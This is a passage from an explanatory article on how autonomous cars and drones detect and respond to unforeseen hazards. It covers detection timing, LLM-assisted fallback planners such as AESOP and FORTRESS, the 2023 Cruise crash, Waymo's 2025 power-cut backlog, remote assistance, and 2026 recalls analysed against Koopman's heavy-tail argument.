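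The most favourable times come from a simulation. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Fast Online Digital Twinning on FPGA for Mission Critical Applications*, designed a version of MERINDA for a larger chip and applied it to a model of the F-8 aircraft, with a mid-air collision as the hazard. They report times from 0.04 to 1.04 seconds, depending on the size of the model, against 0.32 to 1.54 seconds for a mobile GPU. They compare these times with the five seconds that, according to an earlier study, a pilot typically needs to respond to a collision threat.

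The comparison unfairly favors the FPGA because a pilot's five seconds include noticing the threat and responding to it, while the FPGA's time covers only recovering the equations. The mobile GPU also finishes well within five seconds, so the pilot baseline gives no reason to prefer the FPGA.

The times are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the number of simulated clock cycles by the length of a cycle. Their figures imply a cycle of 2.4 microseconds, about 400 times as long as a cycle on the PYNQ-Z2. Either the unit is wrong or the total includes repetitions that the paper doesn't describe. The design software also estimates that even the smallest version needs 314,433 look-up tables, more than the roughly 252,000 on the chip. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is an overestimate and advise testing on a real board.

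A program can also take longer to run when it shares a computer with other programs. *FALCON* (2026) describes an FPGA board that processes camera images for driving. One stage of the processing normally took 52.5 milliseconds, but it took up to 88.7 milliseconds when other programs were using the memory heavily. A car's safety calculation has to allow for the longer time. Model recovery could cause such delays if it shared a computer with the car's perception software.

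| Task | Computing time | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Process a radar frame and calculate a dodge | 0.014 s | Drone in flight |
| One stage of camera processing | 0.053 s, at most 0.089 s under load | Computer board |
| Recover F-8 equations on the larger chip | 0.04–1.04 s | Simulated chip |
| Recover F-8 equations on the PYNQ-Z2 | 20.8 s | Computer board, simulated aircraft |
| Recover equations labelled as a car's | 21.2 s | Computer board |
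| Recover insulin equations | 254 s | Computer board, patient data |

Only the first row comes from a moving vehicle, and that system tracks an obstacle without recovering any equations.

### Waiting for evidence

A faster chip shortens the calculation but not the wait for the data. The software's total delay has two parts:

t_U = t_evidence + t_computing

Xu and colleagues generated 200 seconds of data for each simulated system. MERINDA might need less, but a car that had to collect that much would travel 4 kilometres before it could start computing. It would cover another 425 metres during 21 seconds of computing, so a chip that recovered the equations instantly would eliminate only those 425 metres.

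Shorter windows can also use up most of the available time. In the snow example, a monitor that needs 20 readings at ten per second uses 2 of the 2.5 seconds. At the same rate, CUSUM takes 1.2 seconds to detect an unknown change, which is nearly half the time. If engineers know which coefficient may change, recursive least squares needs only two short calculations per reading, so nearly all of its delay comes from waiting for readings.

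*EdgeFlowNet* (2024), which describes a fast vision system for small robots, gives a formula for the case where one reading isn't reliable enough:

τ = N·τ_p + τ_A

N is the number of readings the robot needs, τ_p is the time to process each one, and τ_A is the delay from the robot's own movement. By the paper's calculation, faster processing would raise a drone's safe top speed by about 77%, even with some loss of accuracy. But the improvement stops once the processor keeps up with the sensor. If a camera takes 30 images per second and the robot needs five, at least 0.13 seconds pass between the first image and the fifth.

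Mandaokar and Rinner tested how the radar's frame rate affects whether their drone detects a thrown ball early enough. They replayed 300 recorded throws using only every third radar frame, which cut the rate from 100 to 33 frames per second. The number of throws the software detected early enough, by their formula, fell from 283 to 183. They calculate that processing each frame 10 milliseconds faster would gain only 0.15 metres at the highest closing speed. Detecting the ball from further away would help far more.

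The time needed to detect a rotor failure can depend on whether a sensor measures it directly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, simulated a quadrotor flying a figure of eight at 2 m/s. When a motor stopped, the software detected the failure in 0.028 seconds because a sensor measures the motor's speed. When a propeller came off, the motor kept turning, so the software had to infer the lost thrust from the drone's motion, which took 0.184 seconds. The software ran 200 times per second in both cases, so a faster computer would have removed little of the difference.

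A short delay in detection can still determine whether the drone recovers. With a rival method that took 0.253 seconds to detect the lost propeller, the drone recovered in 60% of simulated flights, compared with 90% for the faster method. Each group had only 20 flights, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues warn that after a certain delay the drone may be unable to recover. Even after prompt detection, the drone took nearly 3 seconds to steady its tilt, and it kept spinning.

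Zhou and colleagues use a different test during take-off, when the drone is close to the ground. A normal vertical take-off involves almost no sideways acceleration, so a strong sideways movement is immediate evidence of a failure. The software detected the failure within 0.020 seconds. These detection times come from simulation, although the team later flew a real drone with a failed rotor through a forest. The designers had also listed the faults in advance, so they could choose a suitable signal for each, which they could not do for an unknown unknown.

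### Slowing down

A vehicle can gain time by going slower. If the queue is D metres away when the car reaches the snow, the time available for detection is

t_U = D/v − v/(2μg) − t_r

For D = 120 metres, a car arriving at 20 m/s has 2.5 seconds to respond, compared with 5.4 seconds at 15 m/s and 10.2 seconds at 10 m/s. Halving the speed from 20 to 10 m/s roughly quadruples the time, because the car takes longer to reach the queue and needs less distance to stop.

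Slowing down helps the drone less, because much of the closing speed comes from the ball. The tennis ball closed at 11.4 m/s when the drone hovered and 14.6 m/s when it flew forward. If the radar detects the ball at 8 metres, hovering increases the available time from 0.16 to 0.30 seconds, but the drone still has to dodge.

On a busy road, slowing down also brings the car closer to the vehicle behind. If the following driver brakes equally hard but t seconds later, the gap shrinks by

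speed reduction × t

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, slowing from 20 to 15 m/s shortens the gap by 7.5 metres, and stopping shortens it by 30. A car with a lorry 20 metres behind it can therefore slow down a little, but if it stops suddenly to avoid a collision, the lorry could hit it.

Braking in a bend is dangerous for another reason. The tyres have to share their grip between turning and slowing down. On snow with μ = 0.3, they can supply at most 2.9 m/s² of acceleration in total. A bend with a radius of 150 metres already requires v²/r = 2.7 m/s² at 20 m/s. The two act at right angles, so the largest deceleration available is

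√(2.94² − 2.67²) ≈ 1.2 m/s²

Harder braking makes the car slide. On a dry road, the same bend would leave about 7.4 m/s² for braking. A planner that hasn't yet detected the snow could therefore lose control by braking at a rate that would be safe on a dry road.

An aeroplane has even less freedom to slow down. At a given wing angle, lift is proportional to the square of the airspeed, so halving the speed cuts the lift to a quarter. The aircraft can compensate by raising its nose, but only until the wing stalls.

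## Fallback plans and human help

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air while its software works out what has gone wrong. A hovering drone or a car can stop, if it notices the problem early enough and has somewhere safe to wait. A recovery set is a set of states that the vehicle can reach and then stay in, such as standing on the ground in an empty field. Formally, for every state x in the set R, some permitted control u must keep the next state in R:

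f(x, u) ∈ R

Contingency planning means preparing a backup before anything goes wrong. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, 2022) describes two driving policies trained for a left turn across oncoming traffic. One was fast, and training rewarded the other for driving differently. During the turn, a planner simulates both policies against the possible behaviours of the oncoming drivers and picks the one that collides less often. The method relies on a list of those behaviours, which here were slowing down for the car and not slowing down. No such list exists for an unknown unknown, so the vehicle has to keep several backups ready without knowing which it will need.

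### AESOP

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast monitor, a slower language model and a planner that keeps fallback plans available.

The fast monitor works on text. An object detector lists what the camera sees, such as "drone on the red box", and a small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. AESOP stores the embeddings e₁ to e_N from normal operation and scores a new embedding e by its closest match:

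s(e) = −max_i (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose the stored embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A new embedding of (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is −0.96. For (−0.6, 0.8), the similarities are −0.6 and 0, so the score rises to 0, which means that the scene resembles none of the stored ones.

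To set the alarm threshold τ, the software scores each stored embedding against all the others. τ is the smallest value that is at least as high as a fraction α of these scores. With 1,000 stored embeddings and α = 0.95, τ is the 950th smallest score.

An alarm starts the slower language model, which receives a description of the scene, the task and the available fallbacks. It outputs 0 if the vehicle can carry on, or the number of a fallback if it can't. The model can take seconds to respond, and by then the vehicle may no longer be able to reach a fallback that was available when the alarm went off.

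AESOP's planner therefore computes one normal path, numbered 0, and one recovery path for each fallback i. Every recovery path has to end in its recovery set Rᵢ within a horizon of T steps. All the paths share their first command, so the next step never rules out the fallbacks. The recovery paths also stay identical for K steps, the longest time the language model may take:

xᵢ(t+T+1) ∈ Rᵢ

uᵢ(t) = u₀(t)

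uᵢ(t+k) = uⱼ(t+k), for k = 0, …, K

When the alarm sounds, the vehicle follows the shared part of the recovery paths and leaves it only once the answer arrives.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and can either stop in its lane or pull into a lay-by that ends 70 metres ahead. It brakes at 3 m/s², and the language model needs 3 seconds to respond. If the car holds its speed, it covers 45 metres in that time. It then needs 37.5 metres to stop but has only 25 left, so it can no longer use the lay-by. If it brakes for the first second and then holds 12 m/s, it covers 37.5 metres while waiting. It then needs 24 metres to stop and has 32.5 left, so both options are still open.

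Sinha and colleagues prove that at least one fallback always remains reachable, and that the vehicle arrives in the chosen recovery set within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the planner finds a solution at the start, the language model responds within K steps, the recovery sets are safe, and the model f is correct, which it would not be if there were ice in the lay-by.

### Tests on drones and simulated cars

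In simulation, a drone flew towards a goal with four possible landing areas nearby. A dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and the planner allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to choose an area. Sinha and colleagues ran 500 such scenarios with three planners:

| Planner | Reached the chosen area |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths ready but ignores the waiting time | 23% |
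| AESOP | 100% |

The second planner did so badly because the drone kept flying while the planner waited, which changed the areas the drone could reach. AESOP's perfect score follows from its design. The score shows that the drone reached whichever area the language model chose, but it doesn't measure whether the choice was good.

Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. The drone diverted to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and hovered in a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the monitor, and the drone slowed down until the language model judged the keyboard harmless.

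The object detector and the embedding together took 0.053 seconds on the test computer, or about 19 checks per second. The whole control loop could run about ten times per second. The language model ran in the cloud and was much slower. The researchers timed 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of them. About one answer in 20 would therefore arrive later than the proof allows, although none did during the flights. The researchers don't specify what the vehicle should do if an answer is late.

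A better model would have taken too long. The accuracy figures below come from written scenarios for an air taxi, all unusual but only some dangerous. The times come from the drone tests.

| Model, reasoning step by step | Dangerous scenes that led to a fallback | Harmless scenes that led to one | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

The drone used GPT-3.5 because GPT-4's average response time exceeded the drone's 10-second planning horizon. The drone could wait 4.3 seconds because its top speed was 1 m/s. A car at 20 m/s would travel 86 metres in that time.

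False alarms are a further problem. In the written scenarios, the researchers set the threshold so that 5% of normal scenes exceeded it. At ten checks per second, this would trigger an alarm every two seconds on average, and the vehicle would spend most of its time waiting for answers. For the real drone, they instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a separate recording. That isn't possible for unknown unknowns, because it requires recorded examples of the anomalies.

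The car tests covered detection only, so no car carried out a fallback. In images from the CARLA simulator, the anomalies were a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights.

| Monitor | Familiar routes: caught / false alarms | New routes: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding (Mistral) | 95% / 5% | 96% / 19% |
| Image embedding (CLIP) | 86% / 5% | 99% / 57% |

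On new routes, the image monitor flagged more than half of the normal scenes because they looked different. The text monitor did better, but the researchers had given it a corrected list of the objects in each image. When it used the object detector's own output instead, the text monitor's accuracy fell from 94% to about 70%.

### Finding a fallback during the trip

AESOP can choose only among recovery sets that engineers have listed. Its successor, FORTRESS, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), looks for new ones while the vehicle is moving. It receives only general descriptions, such as "empty flat roofs". A model trained on images and text finds matching places in the camera view, and FORTRESS stores their coordinates.

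A second model lists broad kinds of danger h, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS then measures the distance d_h(x) between the embedding of that danger and a description of the surroundings at position x. The hazard score is

θ_h(x) = Δ_h − d_h(x)

A positive score marks the place as unsafe. The software sets Δ_h so that few descriptions from normal operation come that close to the danger. Suppose Δ is 0.30 for "worker injury". A ladder at a distance of 0.35 scores −0.05 and is safe, while a person on a ladder, at 0.22, scores 0.08 and is not. The planner then looks for the path τ whose worst point is least hazardous:

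τ\* = arg min_τ max_h max_x θ_h(x)

If even that path has a positive score, it tries another landing place.

Before an alarm, the test drone took 5.8 seconds to find landing places and between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds to list dangers, depending on the model. After an alarm, it needed only about 1.3 seconds to check for hazards and plan a path.

The hazard check depends heavily on the embedding model. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, three embedding models reached balanced accuracies of 90%, 73% and 66%. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe scenes caught and the share of safe scenes passed.) The best model on the robot data was the worst on written scenarios for boats, so a developer relying on the boat results could have picked the wrong one. Ganai and colleagues also note that their method handles only fixed destinations and that people still write the general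 descriptions.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) is closer to AESOP's approach. A model uses a boat's camera image to select one of several prepared manoeuvres, which a human can override. The researchers tested it on 40 harbour scenes and ran the full sequence of alarm, manoeuvre and override on the water.

### What a drone and a car can fall back on

| Vehicle | Fallback | What it needs | What can go wrong |
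|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Hover | Working rotors, a good position estimate | The battery runs down |
| Drone | Land | Clear ground within reach | People, fire or water below |
| Drone | Return | Enough battery, a clear route | The fault gets worse on the way |
| Car | Stop in its lane | Brakes and grip | Following traffic hits it, or it blocks the road |
| Car | Pull over | A free shoulder and a safe way to reach it | It hits something on the way |

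Sinha and colleagues treated hovering as a recovery set, and their model of the drone's motion allows it to hover forever. A real drone's battery runs out. If it has 20 minutes left and needs 8 to fly home with a reserve, it can hover for 12 minutes before it loses the option of returning, so hovering only postpones the decision. Hovering also depends on the rotors and the position estimate, either of which may have caused the alarm.

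A stopped car needs no power to stay where it is, but other vehicles can hit it. The industry calls the car's final stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, which may not be the safest option. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), the concept assumes that less motion means less risk.

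That assumption depends on where the car stops. *Automated vehicles* (2026) says that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, especially on a motorway, and that a motorway traffic lane is usually unsafe. There is therefore good reason to move a car that has stopped in a lane, although moving it has its own risks. The ranking is illustrative and not based on measured risks. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a manoeuvre planned without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk".

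### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, seriously injured her while carrying out a fallback plan. Cruise (2024) published a report on the accident by its law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

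| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake from 19 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | The software registers abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop |
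| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. To avoid it, the taxi would have had to start braking the instant the woman landed in its lane. Koopman argues the taxi should have reacted earlier, because it had tracked her and the Nissan on paths that could meet.

The taxi moved the second time because its software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map. The side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, yet the software never identified them as part of a person. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

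AESOP's guarantee would not have helped by itself. A model that describes only the car's position and speed has no variable for a person under the car, so under such a model, being stopped at the roadside qualifies as a recovery set and the path there is acceptable too.

But AESOP's rule of keeping options open would have helped. If the taxi had stayed put, it could still have pulled over later, but nobody could undo the dragging. The taxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving, and it was already in motion when its remote staff connected, within five seconds. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if they block traffic. He suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road so quickly.

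### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and that others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them.

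Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

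It is cautious for a car to wait for confirmation at a dark traffic signal, but many cars waiting at once can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need. A recovery set calculated for one vehicle doesn't account for this, because the safety of stopping also depends on how many other cars are stopping.

Test results can hide the same problem. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a ladder of fallbacks: stop, reverse to the last safe position, look for a new plan and, if those fail, ask a human. It recommends reporting how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly. The ladder also depends on braking being safe in every state within the robot's operating limits. That assumption fits poorly at a dark intersection full of waiting cars or in a motorway lane.

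### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, human staff advise a driverless car or confirm its decisions from a distance, while the car's own software keeps driving. They may confirm that a junction is clear or say what colour a traffic light is. Koopman notes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a company's safety policy may forbid them to move a car remotely.

Koopman estimates that staff may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. A car at 20 m/s covers 600 metres in 30 seconds, far more than the 52 metres available in the snow example. Remote assistance therefore cannot replace a fallback, because the car has to reach a safe state before the staff can help.

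Staff also become scarce when many cars meet the same surprise. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has ten remote assistants, each of whom answers two requests per minute. If each car normally asks once every two hours, about 8 requests arrive per minute, and the staff can handle 20. In a power cut, each car might ask after an average of 25 minutes of driving, which raises demand to 40 requests per minute. The queue grows until the number of waiting cars, B, is so large that the others send only 20 requests per minute:

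(1,000 − B) / 25 = 20, so B = 500

Half the fleet is then standing still, and each request takes about 25 minutes. Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would clear most of the queue. Waymo is reducing requests by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This also removes a human check from some crossings, so it is safe only if the cars judge those junctions well without help. The 7,000 crossings are only modest evidence that they do, because Waymo doesn't report how many of them needed confirmation.

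In 2026, Koopman called for companies to plan for such surges, including those after hurricanes and earthquakes, and to treat remote staff as essential to safety. He argued that remote assistance has four requirements. The car must detect when it needs help, which the Cruise taxi failed to do. Staff must understand the scene, which may require footage from before the request. They must have enough time and authority to solve the problem. They must also rarely make mistakes, because a car that needs help identifying the colour of a traffic light cannot detect a wrong answer.

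Knowing when to ask for help may be the hardest of the four. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. More staff would not help a car that enters a closed lane without recognising a problem.

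Waymo describes a smaller role for remote staff. It says its cars are designed to handle dark signals themselves, and that it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment. Koopman rejects the idea that staff merely give optional advice. The power cut partly supports him, because cars waiting for an answer held up traffic, but it doesn't show that those cars would have crossed dangerously without an answer.

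Koopman also claims that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of his four conditions. That is almost true by definition, because any car that makes a mistake without asking counts as having failed to ask. Better evidence would be how often staff reject what a car was about to do, and how often those rejections are wrong. Waymo's account of the power cut omits both figures, as well as the number of staff on duty and how long the cars waited. A week after the power cut, Roy (2025) reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* that experts were calling for regulation of remote operations and that California's regulators were looking into the incident.

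## Correcting a whole fleet after a surprise

A fallback or a remote assistant may get one car through a surprise, but every other car with the same software still has the same gap. To close such gaps, operators usually record each failure, restrict where or when the cars may drive, change the software, test the change and release it to the whole fleet.

Waymo went through most of this loop with a fault involving school buses. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the cause to a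 feature that keeps its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until an August software release changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved.

Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17, up to 56 days after the first known event. By then it had received 12 citations for this behaviour. It didn't decide on a recall until December 2, after the repair was complete. A software recall of this kind is mainly a formal report of a safety defect, and the cars don't have to return to a workshop.

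A software release had caused the fault, so the loop can create surprises as well as remove them. The correction may also have failed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

### The heavy-tail argument

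Koopman doubts that any company can reach acceptable safety by repeating this loop. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives a numerical version of the argument, which has four premises, some of them implicit:

1. Dangerous situations come in a great many kinds. Each kind is rare, but together they are common enough to matter. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.
2. Developers discover most of these kinds only by meeting them on the road, because simulations and test tracks cover only what somebody has thought of.
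3. A correction removes the kind of situation that prompted it and few others.
4. No company can drive far enough before release to meet most of the kinds.

If all four are true, the rate of dangerous surprises stops falling once the common problems are gone, no matter how long testing continues. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a car also needs a way to detect a surprise and stay safe while it lasts.

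Two imaginary fleets show why the number of kinds matters so much:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises before any fix | One per 100,000 miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| Surprises after ten fixes | None | One per 100,010 miles |

Counting surprises per mile before the fixes would not distinguish the two fleets. Ten fixes eliminate the surprises in fleet A but reduce them by only 0.01% in fleet B. After 200 million miles, about as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver, fleet B would have had about 2,000 surprises but encountered only 2% of the possible kinds. Halving its rate of surprises would take about 7 billion miles.

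Koopman's example has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal 1% of them, and fixing all of those would lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A growing fleet makes the problem more visible, as Koopman pointed out again in 2026. If 4,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day and surprises occur once per 100,000 miles, the fleet will encounter six a day. At the same rate, a test fleet of 40 cars would encounter one about every 17 days, and engineers would have time to investigate each.

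The heavy-tail premise is an empirical claim, and Koopman put a question mark after it on his 2018 slide. The premise about corrections is the most doubtful, because one change can cover many kinds at once. A car that learns to stop for anything solid in its lane doesn't need separate training for sofas, ladders and fallen trees. If each fix in fleet B removed 1,000 kinds, ten fixes would cut the rate by 10% and a hundred could cut it to zero.

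But some corrections don't fix every failure of the kind that prompted them. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training is to blame, since engineers can't easily tell which new data will change an unwanted behavior. Whether the correction loop works therefore depends largely on how well corrections carry over to situations nobody has encountered yet.

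### Why rare failures teach so little

Rare events are hard to learn from even after a fleet has recorded some. A network learns by averaging many small adjustments, one from each training example. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that ordinary driving contributes almost nothing to this average except noise. They compare an average over all the data with one that counts only the informative examples. If those make up a share ρ of the data, the variance of the ordinary average is larger by a factor of at least

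1/ρ

When one example in a million is informative, the variance is a million times larger. This result assumes that ordinary scenes typically produce adjustments as large as those from critical scenes, which Liu and Feng consider plausible early in training.

The obvious solution is to train only on the critical scenes, but someone must first decide which scenes are critical. Liu and Feng advise against using only crashes. The training data must also include near misses that the car handled correctly, or the network will receive only penalties and no rewards.

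The last few kinds of failure also take disproportionately long to find. In fleet A, it takes about 29 surprises on average to meet all ten kinds, and ten of those are needed to meet the tenth. For this reason, Chang, Shen and colleagues argue that developers should design tests for failures that haven't happened yet instead of waiting to patch the next one.

A proper test of a correction uses situations that played no part in developing it. If engineers rebuild a failed encounter in simulation and change the software until the car passes, the car is free only of the faults that those tests can reveal. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox", after an older idea in software testing. The car may still fail when cones are arranged slightly differently.

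### Counting surprises

A company can measure how often surprises still occur. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes the surprise arrival rate, which counts only events that expose a gap in the requirements or in the description of the operating conditions. A programming slip doesn't count, because the engineers knew what the software should have done. Not every takeover by a safety driver counts either, because drivers take over for many reasons. If surprises occur every hour in testing, they will probably occur about that often after release.

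The rate alone can't distinguish fleet A from fleet B, but an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking can. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

The estimate is N₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. After 100 million miles, each fleet has had about 1,000 surprises. In fleet A, each kind has occurred about 100 times and none just once, so the estimate is 0. In fleet B, about 990 kinds have occurred once and 5 twice, so the estimate is 990/1,000, or 99%. Dividing N₁ by the distance driven gives the rate of new kinds, which is one per 101,000 miles in fleet B. Surprises would continue at roughly that rate if the engineers fixed everything they had seen.

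A kind of event seen only once could easily have been missed, so when many kinds have been seen only once, there are probably many others that haven't been seen at all.

Companies could use the estimate to test Koopman's first premise with data they already have, but a working fleet often violates the estimate's assumptions. It assumes that observations are independent and that the mix of situations and the software stay the same. Each software release changes which situations are surprises. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) makes the same objection to reliability models that assume a constant failure rate per mile. It adds that models that extrapolate the gains from earlier fixes sometimes give seriously wrong predictions.

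A company also has to notice surprises to count them. If it investigates only crashes, it will record few surprises, and its estimate will look better than it should. Neither measure accounts for severity, so a car that stops too long for a street parade counts the same as one that drives into a work crew.

### Waymo's floods and closed lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls partly test the argument. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 cars.

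These restrictions were an interim remedy. The May 6 filing describes the final remedy as still in development, and NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to file an amended report describing that remedy.

The freeway case took longer and went through the loop more than once:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
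| From April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software and, from June 25, begins to resume freeway driving |
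| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo reduces its cars' exposure to freeway closures |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the spring entries. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and others gave too much weight to avoiding different hazards on the freeway. To illustrate the second fault with invented numbers, a planner that assigns a penalty of 5 to staying close behind a swerving lorry and 3 to crossing a line of cones will cross the cones. It will do so even if it has detected every cone, so better cameras would not help.

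The June software addressed both causes. It improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that passengers were getting freeway rides again by late July.

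The entries in November led to the ban. On November 5, three cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. Waymo tightened its restrictions that day, but the three entries of November 9 followed, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) notes.

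California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on November 11 and made the decision public on November 17. It called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment. The order applies only in California, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in every market. According to Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech*, Waymo must show that its cars detect closures, roadworks and emergency vehicles and respond correctly to them before it can get its permission back. Waymo is testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, but it still had no final remedy at the end of November.

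Reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 cars for each, including cars with either the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 cars. The June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, was also 3,871 cars, so the lower figure was probably taken from that recall by mistake.

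The other November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly for an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the software did not keep following the officer's command while the officer was hidden. Uber's software had a related flaw in Tempe, where it stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo finished installing a correction on November 6, about six months after the crash.

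### Does the record fit the argument?

The recalls fit Koopman's conclusion better than his premises. Surprises kept coming after the corrections, as he predicted, but under the heavy-tail argument, most of them should have been new kinds of failure, each too rare to have turned up before. Instead, Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, a problem its engineers had known about since April at the latest and had tried to fix at least twice.

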